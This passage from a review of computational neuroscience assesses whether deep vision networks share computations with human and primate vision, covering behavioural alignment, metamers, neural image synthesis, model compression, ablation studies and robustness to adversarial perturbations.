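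Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) showed in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that a network can match human behaviour much more closely without any change to its weights. The previous record for this match belonged to Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures. Some of them suspected that learning to generate images had made it more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with text, without changing the network.

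| Observer | Error consistency with people | Preference for shape over texture | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B, a very large transformer | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP with blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring halved the gap Imagen had left. Part of the gain may come from accuracy, which fell to the human level and so raised the highest kappa the network could reach. But Imagen was about as accurate and scored only 0.31, so matching human accuracy isn't enough. Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because the eye and the first stages of visual processing also lose fine detail when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. If they are right, some of the apparent difference in how networks and people recognise objects came from how sharp the picture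 was.

Another 2026 study, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, varied the strength of several distortions and found that people agreed with each other more than with almost any model. Models were also more uneven than people, performing well under some distortions and badly under others, as one would expect if the two relied on different features.

Athreya and Malladi (2026) report the broadest recent measurements in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They tested 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones, on 80 black silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those matched the error consistency between people (0.489). All four were commercial, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of the human figure. At least on this task, then, some networks' errors are no longer clearly less human than a person's.

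Silhouettes are a favourable test, though, because they were the only altered images in the 2020 study on which more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. The test also has only eighty images, far below the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend. The human responses have been public for years, so a commercial model could have been trained on them. The models ranked in quite a different order on the other tasks that Athreya and Malladi used, such as picking the odd colour out of three.

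Athreya and Malladi also show algebraically that their version of kappa is a rescaled covariance between whether the model gets an image right and how many people do, so it measures shared difficulty. Some images are hard for any observer. For example, the outline of a bottle seen end-on has almost no features that identify it as a bottle. Two systems could find the same silhouettes hard for that reason alone, even if one traced the whole outline and the other looked for distinctive corners.

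### The argument for controlled experiments

That worry applies to neural scores as well, and it is central to the best-known critique of the field, *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022). Several of them restate the argument in Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), *MindSet*. It has five steps:

1. Most benchmarks use collections of pictures in which nobody has varied one feature while holding the others fixed.
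2. Features go together in such pictures. An elephant has both an elephant's outline and an elephant's skin.
3. A network that relies on skin can therefore predict the responses of an animal that relies on outline.
4. A good score doesn't show which feature the network uses. To find out, researchers have to separate the features in controlled experiments, as psychologists do.
5. Networks with good scores have failed many of these experiments, and researchers have never tried them on many others.

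Bowers and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores don't support the claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision.

The first step is slightly too strong. The macaque experiments put objects on random backgrounds, and Biscione and colleagues acknowledge that Brain-Score now includes some stimuli from psychology. But the third step is well supported. People shown a cat with an elephant's skin almost always answer "cat". According to Wichmann and Geirhos, networks trained on ImageNet favoured the texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on the architecture. Ordinary photographs hid this difference because an object's shape and texture nearly always suggest the same answer.

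In their reply, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) accept that some claims about networks were exaggerated and that many of the failures are real, but they object to drawing conclusions about networks in general from those failures. Networks used to favour texture, and some now favour shape about as strongly as people do. Most networks learned only from still photographs, so it is unsurprising that they fail at tasks far from that training. For many of the psychological effects in question, no other model that takes an image as input does better. They would treat the failures as things for future models to explain.

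Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, go further with an early version of the argument that the mismatch grows as networks become more accurate. In human maps like those that Linsley and colleagues later used, people marked animals' faces and cars' wheels and headlights. In a picture of a hare, they marked almost only the head, while a vision transformer relied partly on the grass. Linsley and Serre disagree with Bowers and colleagues mainly about the cause. They blame the training data and objectives rather than the architecture, because adding the human maps to a network's training made it noticeably more human-like.

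These two replies give good reasons to keep working with networks, but they don't show that a high score implies a shared way of seeing, and they aren't really meant to. The progress they cite can also be narrower than it seems, because fixing one known difference from human vision doesn't necessarily fix the others. ViT-22B nearly matches people's preference for shape, yet its error consistency with people is slightly lower than that of OpenCLIP, which has a much weaker shape preference.

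### A toolbox of psychological tests

*MindSet: Vision* is the critics' attempt to make controlled experiments as easy to run as a benchmark. It provides images for 30 psychological findings, along with code for changing details such as size and background, and three ways to test a network:

- Some tests ask the network to classify altered pictures of familiar objects. In one set, the top half of each silhouette is a mirror image of the original, which changes the overall shape but few of the local details. People find these pictures much harder to recognise, while networks typically do about as well as before.
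- Others compare the activity that different images produce. People see a partly hidden disc as a whole disc behind something else. A similar-looking disc with a real notch cut out of it doesn't have this effect. A network that fills in hidden shapes as people do should represent the hidden disc as closer to a whole one than the notched disc is.
- For visual illusions, researchers train a simple decoder on the network's activity. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. The decoder learns to report the size of a circle from scrambled versions of the display, and then estimates the size of the central circle in the real illusion. If the network shares the illusion, the estimate should be wrong in the same direction as people's.

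Only the last method adds a fitted decoder, which makes its results harder to interpret when the illusion fails to appear. The network may lack the illusion, or the decoder may have learned to read size from activity that the illusion doesn't affect.

Biscione and colleagues tried nine of the experiments on 15 networks, mainly to demonstrate the toolbox, and don't present this as a strong test of any network. The more important change is that to succeed, a model has to respond to a manipulation as people do. Predicting the average response to a varied set of photographs isn't enough.

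### Images made to expose a difference

Psychologists designed the experiments in MindSet to study people. Researchers can also use a network to generate the images most likely to show where it differs from people.

Model metamers are one example. The experimenter records the activity that a photograph produces in one layer of a network, then starts from a different image, such as random noise, and adjusts its pixels until the layer's activity is nearly the same. Later layers then also respond almost identically to the two images. If the network discards the same information as human vision, people should recognise the photographed object in the adjusted image.

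Wichmann and Geirhos report that people could recognise metamers made from early layers but not those made from later layers, which researchers usually compare with IT. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues found the same pattern in many vision and hearing networks. Metamers that people couldn't recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks as well, so each network seems to ignore some differences that its task doesn't require it to ignore. A model's scores on standard brain benchmarks also had little to do with how recognisable its metamers were to people.

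Neural predictivity measured only on photographs can miss this kind of failure entirely. The mapping predicts IT responses from the layer's activity alone, so it must predict the same response to a photograph and to its metamer. If one looks like a dog and the other like coloured static, IT almost certainly responds to them differently, so the prediction is wrong for at least one of them.

Controversial stimuli, which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced in 2020, compare two networks, whereas metamers test one at a time. The experimenter adjusts an image until one network confidently classifies it as, say, a 3 and the other confidently classifies it as a 7. At most one of these answers can match what a person sees, so a single human judgement counts against at least one network. Ordinary images rarely distinguish between good networks, because good networks classify most of them the same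 way.

Golan and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits and to small photographs of objects, and asked people to judge how likely each category was to be present. In both cases, the best model was one that had learned what the images look like as well as how to label them. Networks trained only to assign labels did worse, and no model fully explained the human responses. Unlike in Wolff and colleagues' result with Imagen, resolution was probably not responsible for the difference, because the pictures were tiny for every model.

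Both methods produce very strange images, but people and networks that recognised objects by the same operations should respond alike even to these. A network's failure on them therefore counts against the claim that it shares a computation with people. If the claim is only that the network predicts responses to photographs, its defenders can reasonably say that the failure is irrelevant to everyday vision.

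### Where an object is and where it seems to be

*The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that applied the same logic to object position. It started from the finding that a linear decoder can read an object's position from IT activity. Such a decoder can also read position from artificial networks, often more accurately. For horizontal position, decoded values correlated with true values at about 0.60 for IT and 0.84 for VGG-16.

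In ordinary pictures, objects appear where they actually are, so these figures can't show whether a system represents true or apparent position. To separate the two, Yakubovskaya and colleagues used the motion aftereffect. After someone watches stripes drift to the right for a while, a stationary object looks slightly further left than it is.

Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes, then saw an object for 100 milliseconds and clicked on its centre. Their clicks moved 0.20 degrees to the left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion, a difference of 0.33 degrees. The researchers also fitted a decoder to macaque IT responses recorded without the stripes, then applied it unchanged to responses recorded after them. The decoded positions differed by 0.84 degrees between the two directions of motion, with the same sign as in people.

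A feedforward network can't show this effect, because it has no memory of the stripes. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore gave five networks simulated fatigue, with time constants taken from IT neurons, and also tested two networks designed to handle video or changes over time. The shift was close to zero in all of them. The largest was 0.019 degrees, in the video network SlowFast.

The evidence from IT is weaker than the title suggests. The shift after rightward motion was significant, but the shift after leftward motion, 0.14 degrees, was not. The study also compared neurons in monkeys with perception in people. And the shift could begin in an earlier area that responds to motion and then pass to IT. None of these caveats improves the networks' match to the brain, because the networks showed no shift, regardless of where it begins in the brain.

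The researchers produced shifts in the networks by applying a transformation they had estimated from IT recordings before and after the stripes. This shows that the networks' features could support the effect, but the effect was already built into the transformation. Nobody has yet found a training task that makes a network develop the effect on its own.

### Training on human judgements

If ordinary training doesn't make networks behave like people, they can be trained on human behaviour directly, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). People organise objects at several levels, so that two breeds of dog are very similar, a dog and a fish less so, and a dog and a lorry hardly at all. The study started from the finding that networks capture some of these levels much better than others.

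The researchers first trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three images. They then fine-tuned several large vision networks on the teacher's judgements, so they didn't have to collect human judgements for an enormous number of images. The fine-tuned networks matched human judgements more closely on a range of similarity tasks, including new judgements at different levels of the hierarchy. They also performed better on various ordinary machine-learning tasks and were more robust to distribution shift.

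The practical gains suggest that the human judgements contained useful information that the networks lacked, but they are weaker evidence that the networks now process images as people do. Because the networks were trained on similarity judgements, agreement with those judgements is no longer an independent check, as it is for a goal-driven model. Fine-tuning could also change how a network groups objects while the network still relies on the same textures and backgrounds to recognise them.

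A fairer test uses a different kind of data from the training data. Linsley and colleagues' networks passed such a test, because training them on human feature-importance maps also improved their match with inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Networks trained on similarity judgements could be tested on whether they make the same errors as people on cue-conflict images, or whether people can recognise their metamers.

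## Interventions that connect a good fit to a computation

To find out what a model computes, and whether the brain computes the same thing, researchers have to change something and check the result against a prediction. They can show an animal newly designed images, simplify the model, or remove parts of it. New images have produced the clearest successes so far, but changing the model reveals more about mechanism.

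### Images designed to drive neurons

A fitted model predicts how a neuron will respond to any image, including images that nobody has ever shown to an animal. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used such predictions to control neurons in macaque V4. The method works like this:

1. Record V4 responses to a set of images, and fit a mapping to them from a network trained to name objects.
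2. Start with an arbitrary image and calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the predicted response of a chosen recording site.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the prediction, and repeat many times:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\,\hat{r}(x_t)$$

4. Show the finished image to the monkey and record from the same site.

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\hat{r}$ is the predicted response and $\eta$ is the step size. This is much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

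Bashivan and colleagues tried to push a single site beyond the highest firing rate that natural images produced. According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, the synthetic images drew about 40% more activity on average than natural images did. The researchers also tried to make one site in a group of 5 to 40 highly active while keeping its neighbours quiet, which is harder because neighbouring sites often respond to the same parts of an image. They describe their control of whole groups as imperfect but better than anyone had achieved before.

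This is a much harder test than predicting responses to held-out photographs. The synthetic images differ a lot from the pictures used in the fit, and the model has to correctly predict responses outside the range it was fitted to. A mapping that had only learned the average response to each familiar object would fail. The experiment therefore supports the assumption that a good fit extends to untested images, at least those near a V4 site's preferred pattern.

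Driving a neuron with a synthesized image reveals little about mechanism, though. Suppose two networks predict the same response to every possible image but compute it differently, like the linear networks related by the matrix $A$. Their predictions change by the same amount when any pixel changes, so $\nabla_x\hat{r}$ is identical for both, and the procedure will produce the same picture from the same starting image. If that picture drives the neuron, the result confirms both networks equally. One of the researchers argued to Neuroscience News that the model is already useful whether or not anyone understands how it works.

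### Inception loops

Walker, Cobos and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, ran a similar experiment on V1 in mice. They recorded from thousands of neurons, trained a model on the responses, synthesised the image that should excite each chosen neuron most, and showed those images to the mouse. They trained the whole network to predict neural activity, so the model was not goal-driven. The neurons shared three convolutional layers, and each neuron had its own linear readout. Every neuron's data therefore helped to train the shared layers, which partly made up for the shortage of data that had caused earlier attempts to fit deep networks directly to fail.

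In the preprint of this work, Froudarakis, Tolias and colleagues (2018) report that the synthetic images drove their target cells significantly better than the best stimuli from a linear model. Neuroscientists had expected V1 neurons to prefer simple edges, but Fabian Sinz, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that some of them responded best to checkerboards or sharp corners.

That is a discovery about what the neurons respond to, which a prediction score alone would not have revealed. But several computations can produce a preference for corners. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the strengths, from 0 to 1, of two edges that meet at a corner. One neuron might add them and fire only above a threshold, while another multiplies them:

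$$r_{\text{add}} = \max(0,\; e_1 + e_2 - 1), \qquad r_{\text{multiply}} = e_1 e_2$$

Both neurons respond at full strength to a sharp corner and not at all to a single edge. The most exciting image is therefore the same for both, and an experimenter who looks only for that image can't tell them apart. Their responses differ when the corner is faint. If both edges have a strength of 0.5, the adding neuron does not respond and the multiplying neuron responds at 0.25.

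The image that most excites a neuron can also show only half of what the neuron signals. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* argues that neurons in macaque V1 and V4 can signal one feature by firing more and another by firing less. The study used digital twins, which are models fitted to individual recorded neurons so that researchers can run experiments on the model instead of the animal. It kept only neurons whose average responses had a correlation above 0.4 with the twin's predictions. That left 443 of 453 neurons in V1 but only 205 of 394 in V4. The V4 results from the twins therefore apply to the roughly half of recorded neurons that were easiest to predict, and the others may work differently.

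### Synthetic images in people

Image synthesis also works with functional MRI, though the evidence is weaker. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used ridge regression on about 78,000 features from layers throughout Inception V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, to predict each voxel's response to film clips. They then started with an image of random noise and adjusted it 2,500 times to raise the predicted response of a voxel or a whole region.

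The images were largely consistent with decades of brain imaging. Those for face-selective voxels contained eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective voxels looked like streets and buildings. Images for V2 voxels had high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field that each voxel covers.

Shinkle and Lescroart then scanned two people while they looked at images made for five regions: an early visual area and regions that prefer objects, faces, bodies and scenes. In both people, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them. The difference was significant in three regions for one person, but only in the face region for the other. In another experiment, they made images from the average predictions for four people and showed the images to four others. Three of the five regions responded significantly more to the images made for them, so the effect didn't depend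 only on quirks of one person's brain.

These comparisons were between images made for different regions. An ordinary photograph of a face would also drive a face region more than a synthetic street scene would, so the result shows that the images were selective, but not that the model captures anything about the region beyond its known preference. The macaque experiment was a stricter test because it compared responses to synthetic images with the strongest responses to natural ones.

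### Shrinking a model of V4

If a model is small enough, researchers can follow its operations from pixels to response. Cowley, Stan and colleagues tried this in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (*Nature*, 2026), which also studied macaque V4. Benjamin Cowley told WBHM, in *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, that V4 neurons encode colours, textures, curves and complicated parts of objects.

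The researchers first built a large deep network that predicted V4 responses well, alternating between recording sessions and training so that they could use the model to help choose new images. They then trained much smaller networks to reproduce the large model's responses and pruned unnecessary filters. Training on the large model helps because it can provide noise-free responses to any number of images, whereas a monkey can view only a limited number in a session. The resulting models were at most a thousandth of the original size but predicted the neurons' responses about as accurately.

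The small models had similar filters in their early layers but combined the outputs of those filters differently later on, which gave each model neuron its own preference. Cowley and colleagues traced the steps in a model neuron that detects dots. This dot detector can be drawn in a diagram (ScienceBlog, *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work*), and the team proposed its steps as a hypothesis about the circuit behind dot-selective neurons in V4.

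The compression shows that most of the large model was unnecessary for predicting any one neuron. Because a very small network can also predict the brain's responses, the result weakens the argument that few networks could do so and that one that does must therefore resemble the brain. A defender could reply that the small network learned from the large one, and that nobody had managed to find it by fitting a small network to the recordings from scratch.

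V4 may not use the same steps as the compact model, since several different models could give the same responses. But the compact model is explicit enough to yield specific predictions that experiments could disprove. For example, its equations show whether it adds or multiplies the two edges of a corner, and an experimenter can then test the animal's responses to faint corners. In a model with tens of millions of weights, it is hard even to work out what the prediction is. Testing the proposed circuit directly would require recording from the neurons that feed a dot-selective cell, or silencing them.

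Diamond, writing for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Cowley works, mentions the hope that images which make neurons signal to each other might one day help rebuild synapses lost in Alzheimer's disease. This is very speculative, and it would depend on the images driving the right neurons rather than on the model having the right mechanism.

### How much depends on the method of compression

Other groups have compressed models of visual neurons. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020) argued in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4* that existing models of V4 were hard to interpret because each used hundreds of convolutional filters, so they used compression to look for a smaller set. Deep networks had improved on classical models of V1, but largely by giving up simplicity, so Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) introduced much simpler networks in *A simplified minimodel of visual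 cortical neurons*.

The choice of compression method affects the result. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* compared several methods on functional MRI data. In one dataset, removing whole filters improved predictions in the outer part of V1 and some other areas, while a different method was more accurate in the central parts of V1, V2 and V3. Two methods can therefore keep different parts of the same large model, and an operation that remains after one of them may only reflect how the pruning worked. A sensible precaution would be to compress the same model several times, with different methods and starting points, and trust only the operations that remain repeatedly.

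According to ScienceBlog, compression works for single neurons and small groups, but nobody knows whether it would work for the full variety of millions of cortical cells. Understanding one dot detector is progress, but an animal uses a very large number of neurons together to recognise a cat, and explaining a thousand of them separately might not show how they do it.

### Circuit hypotheses from the retina

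Work on the retina has gone further than the work on V4 because researchers could compare a model's hidden units with real cells. The retina has only a few layers of cells, and its output neurons, the ganglion cells, are easy to record. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2023) fitted a three-layer convolutional network to the responses of ganglion cells to natural scenes. They then compared its hidden units with other experiments' recordings of interneurons, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. Some hidden units behaved very much like the interneurons, even though the model had never been fitted to them.

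This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a good prediction of the output. Many networks could reproduce the ganglion cells' responses, and we would have no reason to expect most of them to contain units that behave like real interneurons.

Tanaka and colleagues had already used retina models to generate hypotheses about circuits in 2019. Instead of asking which hidden units were active, they calculated how much each unit contributed to the response. A simple version of this calculation is

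$$c_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ and $y$ is the output. A unit with an activity of 10 that has no effect on the output contributes nothing, while a unit with an activity of 2 whose effect is 3 contributes 6. Ranking by activity would put the wrong one first. By keeping only the units that contributed to a particular response, Tanaka and colleagues reduced the network to a small circuit for each of several known effects. One of these effects is the burst of firing that some ganglion cells produce when a regular series of flashes suddenly stops. Most of the circuits agreed with existing explanations, and one suggested a new mechanism.

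The same strategy would be much harder to use in IT, which is many more steps from the eye and has less well-known inputs. A layer of a deep network also stands for a whole area rather than a type of cell. Researchers can still apply the general approach by predicting the behaviour of cells not used in the fit and then recording from them.

### What digital twins represent

Two models can predict the same neurons equally well but carry different information. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models of mouse V1, all trained on recordings from three mice moving freely in an arena. Each model took five frames of video from the mouse's viewpoint and predicted the neurons' activity in the next 48 milliseconds. The models had the same recurrent part and training objective, and differed only in the network that processed each frame.

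After training, Lima and colleagues froze the models and fitted a simple linear decoder to their internal activity for each of three tasks. The tasks were to identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had, detect a faint target in noise, and identify which way a cloud of dots was moving. None of the models had been trained on these tasks.

| Model | Prediction of neurons (correlation) | Orientation | Faint target |
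|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional twin | 0.527 | 77.6% | 0.908 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 61.4% | 0.906 |

The SqueezeNet twin and the original twin are almost equally good by the usual measure, with SqueezeNet very slightly ahead. They also detect faint targets equally well, averaged over a range of contrasts, but orientation is much easier to read from the original twin. Motion is hard to read from any of the eight twins. SqueezeNet does best at 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

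Still, across the eight designs, the models that predicted neurons better also tended to do better on orientation and contrast, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.88. The correlation for motion was 0.69, just short of significance. Better predictors also spread their activity over more dimensions, closer to what earlier work had found in mouse V1. These correlations are rough because there were only eight designs, and Lima and colleagues treat them as descriptions of one family of models.

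The original twin may hardly use its extra information about orientation, since a decoder can read features that the model's own readout ignores. The results also don't show which twin is closer to the mouse. To find out, researchers would need to show the mice the same striped patterns, fit the same decoder to their neurons, and compare the decoding accuracy with each twin's.

### Removing parts of a vision model

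Researchers can find out what a model uses by removing a part and measuring what the model can no longer do. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to ResNet-50 in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, building on the contribution analysis from the retina. They calculated how much each channel (the set of units that apply the same filter at different positions) in a layer contributed to the network's top answer for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then looked for groups of channels that tended to contribute together.

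These groups were good predictors of which channels the network relied on. When Melander and colleagues removed 2% of channels, chosen from the groups most closely linked to the black widow spider, the network became much worse at recognising black widows but hardly any worse at other things. When they kept only the most important channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. With groups based on activity, they had to remove more channels to get the same result.

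A strongly active channel can make an answer either more or less likely. Activity in ResNet-50 is always positive after the nonlinearity, so activity alone can't show which effect a channel has. Melander and colleagues found that many channels in early layers had both effects, depending on where in the image their feature appeared, while channels in later layers tended to have only one.

A channel can therefore raise a network's similarity score while counting against the network's answer. But Melander and colleagues did not rank channels by how closely they resembled the brain, so their experiment can't show whether the brain-like channels are the ones that matter.

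### Removing the parts that look like the brain

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did that experiment in language models rather than vision models. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on the words before it. A large language model has thousands of these heads, and researchers can switch each one off by setting its output to zero.

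The task was to complete an abstract pattern. For example, the answer after "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" is "risk". People had done the same task with icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp. Pinier and colleagues used the signal from 17 frontal electrodes in the 600 milliseconds after each time the eyes settled on an icon. They used RSA to measure how closely each attention head's arrangement of the eight patterns, compared across all 28 pairs, resembled the arrangement in the EEG.

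They gave each head two other scores that used no human data. To measure a head's effect on the answer, they scrambled the pattern in a prompt, copied in the head's output from an intact prompt, and checked how much the probability of the right answer rose. To measure how well the head represented the pattern itself, they compared its responses to the same pattern in English words, German words and symbols.

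A head's resemblance to the EEG was almost unrelated to its effect on the answer. Across 17 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the average rank correlation was 0.017, and the highest was 0.077. Pinier and colleagues then removed heads in the order of each score and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads:

| Heads removed first | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
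|---|---|---|
| Greatest effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Best representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most similar to the EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The result in the top row is partly expected, because those heads were chosen for their effect on the task. Comparing the brain-like heads with random ones is fairer. Removing the brain-like heads did more harm than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so resemblance to the EEG carries some information about which heads matter, though not much. In Llama-3.1-70B, the model that Pinier and colleagues studied first, removing the brain-like heads was about as harmful as removing random ones. Removing 125 of the heads with the greatest effect on the answer, about 2.4% of the total, lowered that model's accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing.

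One group of the most brain-like heads in that model attended mainly to the odd one out in a sequence, such as the single "risk" among the hats. All 17 models had such heads, and in every model they attended to much the same places that people looked at. Yet removing them usually did less damage than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was still 63.5% after 800 of them were removed, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. Anyone who compared the model's attention with human gaze would probably have concluded that these heads solve the task.

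This result calls for caution because the EEG target was a single average over people, with only 28 pairs of patterns, and signals from other electrodes or from functional MRI might pick out different heads. A head may also seem unimportant because another part of the network takes over when it is removed. The random heads were not matched by layer, so part of the difference could come from the heads' positions in the network. Pinier and colleagues cite AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), who found units in language models that were both important for the models' performance and more similar to the brain than random units. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected those units for their response to language, not for their match to brain activity on a particular task.

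The results don't transfer directly to vision. A frontal EEG signal from people solving puzzles is very different from spikes in IT, and a network trained to name objects may depend more heavily on the features it shares with the brain. Pinier and colleagues say nobody had run this kind of test before, and no equivalent seems to exist yet for vision models. The closest evidence is Muzellec and Kar's finding that the model units IT predicts best also predict behaviour better, but they didn't remove any units.

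The vision experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could rank the channels in one layer by how well IT neurons predict them, remove the highest-ranked ones, and measure how well the network still tells apart the objects that the monkeys saw. For comparison, they would also need to test the effect of removing other, equally active channels from the same layer, because losing a strong signal usually does more damage whatever it represents. If the network could still tell the objects apart without its IT-like channels, its match with IT would be a poor explanation of how it recognises objects.

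Researchers can intervene in the animal as well as the network by temporarily silencing small patches of a monkey's visual cortex. If the network shares the monkey's computation, removing the units that correspond to a silenced patch should make it confuse the same objects that the monkey confuses while the patch is silenced.

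## Whether brain-like models are more robust

Changes too small for people to notice can make a vision network misclassify a photograph. Networks also tend to make more mistakes than people when pictures are noisy or blurred. Some researchers therefore expect a network that works more like the visual system to be more robust, meaning that it keeps giving the right answer under such changes. This is their main practical claim for brain-like models.

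To make an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ to an image that does the most damage within a fixed limit:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ the image, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the error and $\varepsilon$ the limit. Under the most common kind of limit, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Pixel values normally have 256 levels, so $\varepsilon = 1/255$ allows a change of one level. Distribution shift, which needs no attacker, occurs when the images a network receives in use differ from those it was trained on, perhaps because of fog or a dirty lens. Researchers often simulate it with standard corruptions such as noise and blur.

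Some studies compare many existing models to see whether those that match the brain better are also harder to fool. A correlation could arise because something else, such as the training method, improves both. Other studies add a brain constraint to one network and compare it with an unconstrained version. This is much better evidence that being more brain-like makes a model more robust, as long as the constraint doesn't also introduce something else that helps.

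### Training on neural recordings

For *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) recorded from thousands of neurons in mouse V1 while the animals viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs. Most photographs appeared only once, so the responses were very noisy. The researchers fitted a small convolutional network to the recordings and used its predictions in place of the recorded responses. They then calculated $S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij}$, the similarity between V1's predicted responses to images $i$ and $j$.

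They then trained a ResNet-18 to sort small greyscale pictures into ten categories, with a penalty whenever its own similarities, $S^{\text{net}}_{ij}$, differed from the mouse's:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left[\operatorname{arctanh} S^{\text{net}}_{ij} - \operatorname{arctanh} S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij}\right]^2$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the arctanh function stretches out similarities close to 1 or −1. At the highest level of random noise, the network trained with this penalty classified about 50% of pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The penalized network was slightly less accurate on clean pictures. Li and colleagues also report that it resisted adversarial attacks better.

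The study included two controls. One used shuffled mouse similarities, and the other used similarities from the layer of an ordinary network that earlier work had found most like V1. Both controls helped somewhat, so part of the benefit comes from having a penalty of this kind at all, but neither helped as much as the mouse data.

Training on the raw recordings, however, did not give the same improvement in robustness. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the recordings, which seems likely. But the successful networks learned from another network's predictions of mouse V1 responses, and that network may have added some smoothness. Fitting the same small predictive network to something other than neurons would show how much this smoothness contributed to the robustness.

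Researchers have also trained networks on recordings from monkeys. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, describes a network trained jointly on ImageNet and macaque V1 recordings that focused more on the important parts of an image and less on noise. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) used IT recordings from six macaques to fine-tune CORnet-S, with a training objective that included the network's CKA similarity to IT. This produced a set of networks with varying similarity to IT, and they checked that similarity on animals left out of the training. They conclude that making the networks more like IT made them more robust to attacks and closer to human behaviour.

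Testing networks with a range of similarity to inferior temporal (IT) cortex is more convincing than a single comparison, because it shows whether robustness keeps rising as the match improves. It still doesn't show which features of IT helped. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) mostly reflects the strongest components of a representation, so the networks may have matched only those.

### A simulated V1

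In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues examined both a correlation across models and the effect of changing a model in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They attacked 30 convolutional networks with tiny white-box perturbations, which are computed using the network's weights. They also measured how well each network predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to textures and noise patterns. Networks that predicted these responses better tended to be more accurate under attack, with a correlation of 0.85.

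They then built VOneNets, in which a fixed simulation of V1 replaces the first block of an ordinary network. The simulation has three stages:

1. A set of filters responds to stripes of different tilts, widths and spacings. The researchers drew these properties from distributions measured in macaque V1.
2. Half of the channels behave like V1's simple cells, which are sensitive to the exact position of the stripes. The others behave like complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.
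3. Each unit receives random noise with a variance equal to its activity, to imitate the variability of real neurons.

The rest of the network learns from ImageNet in the usual way. The table compares a VOneNet with three other versions of ResNet-50.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean images | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
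| Trained on adversarial noise and restyled images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The VOneNet resisted attacks almost as well as the adversarially trained network, lost less accuracy on clean images and didn't need the computationally intensive training. Dapello and colleagues found similar gains when they used AlexNet and CORnet-S as the base. But the simulated V1 raised accuracy on corrupted images by only 1.2 percentage points. Of the four categories of corruption, they report gains for noise, blur and digital artefacts, but not for weather. The VOneNet had the best average over attacks and corruptions, but nearly all of its advantage over the ordinary network came from the attacks.

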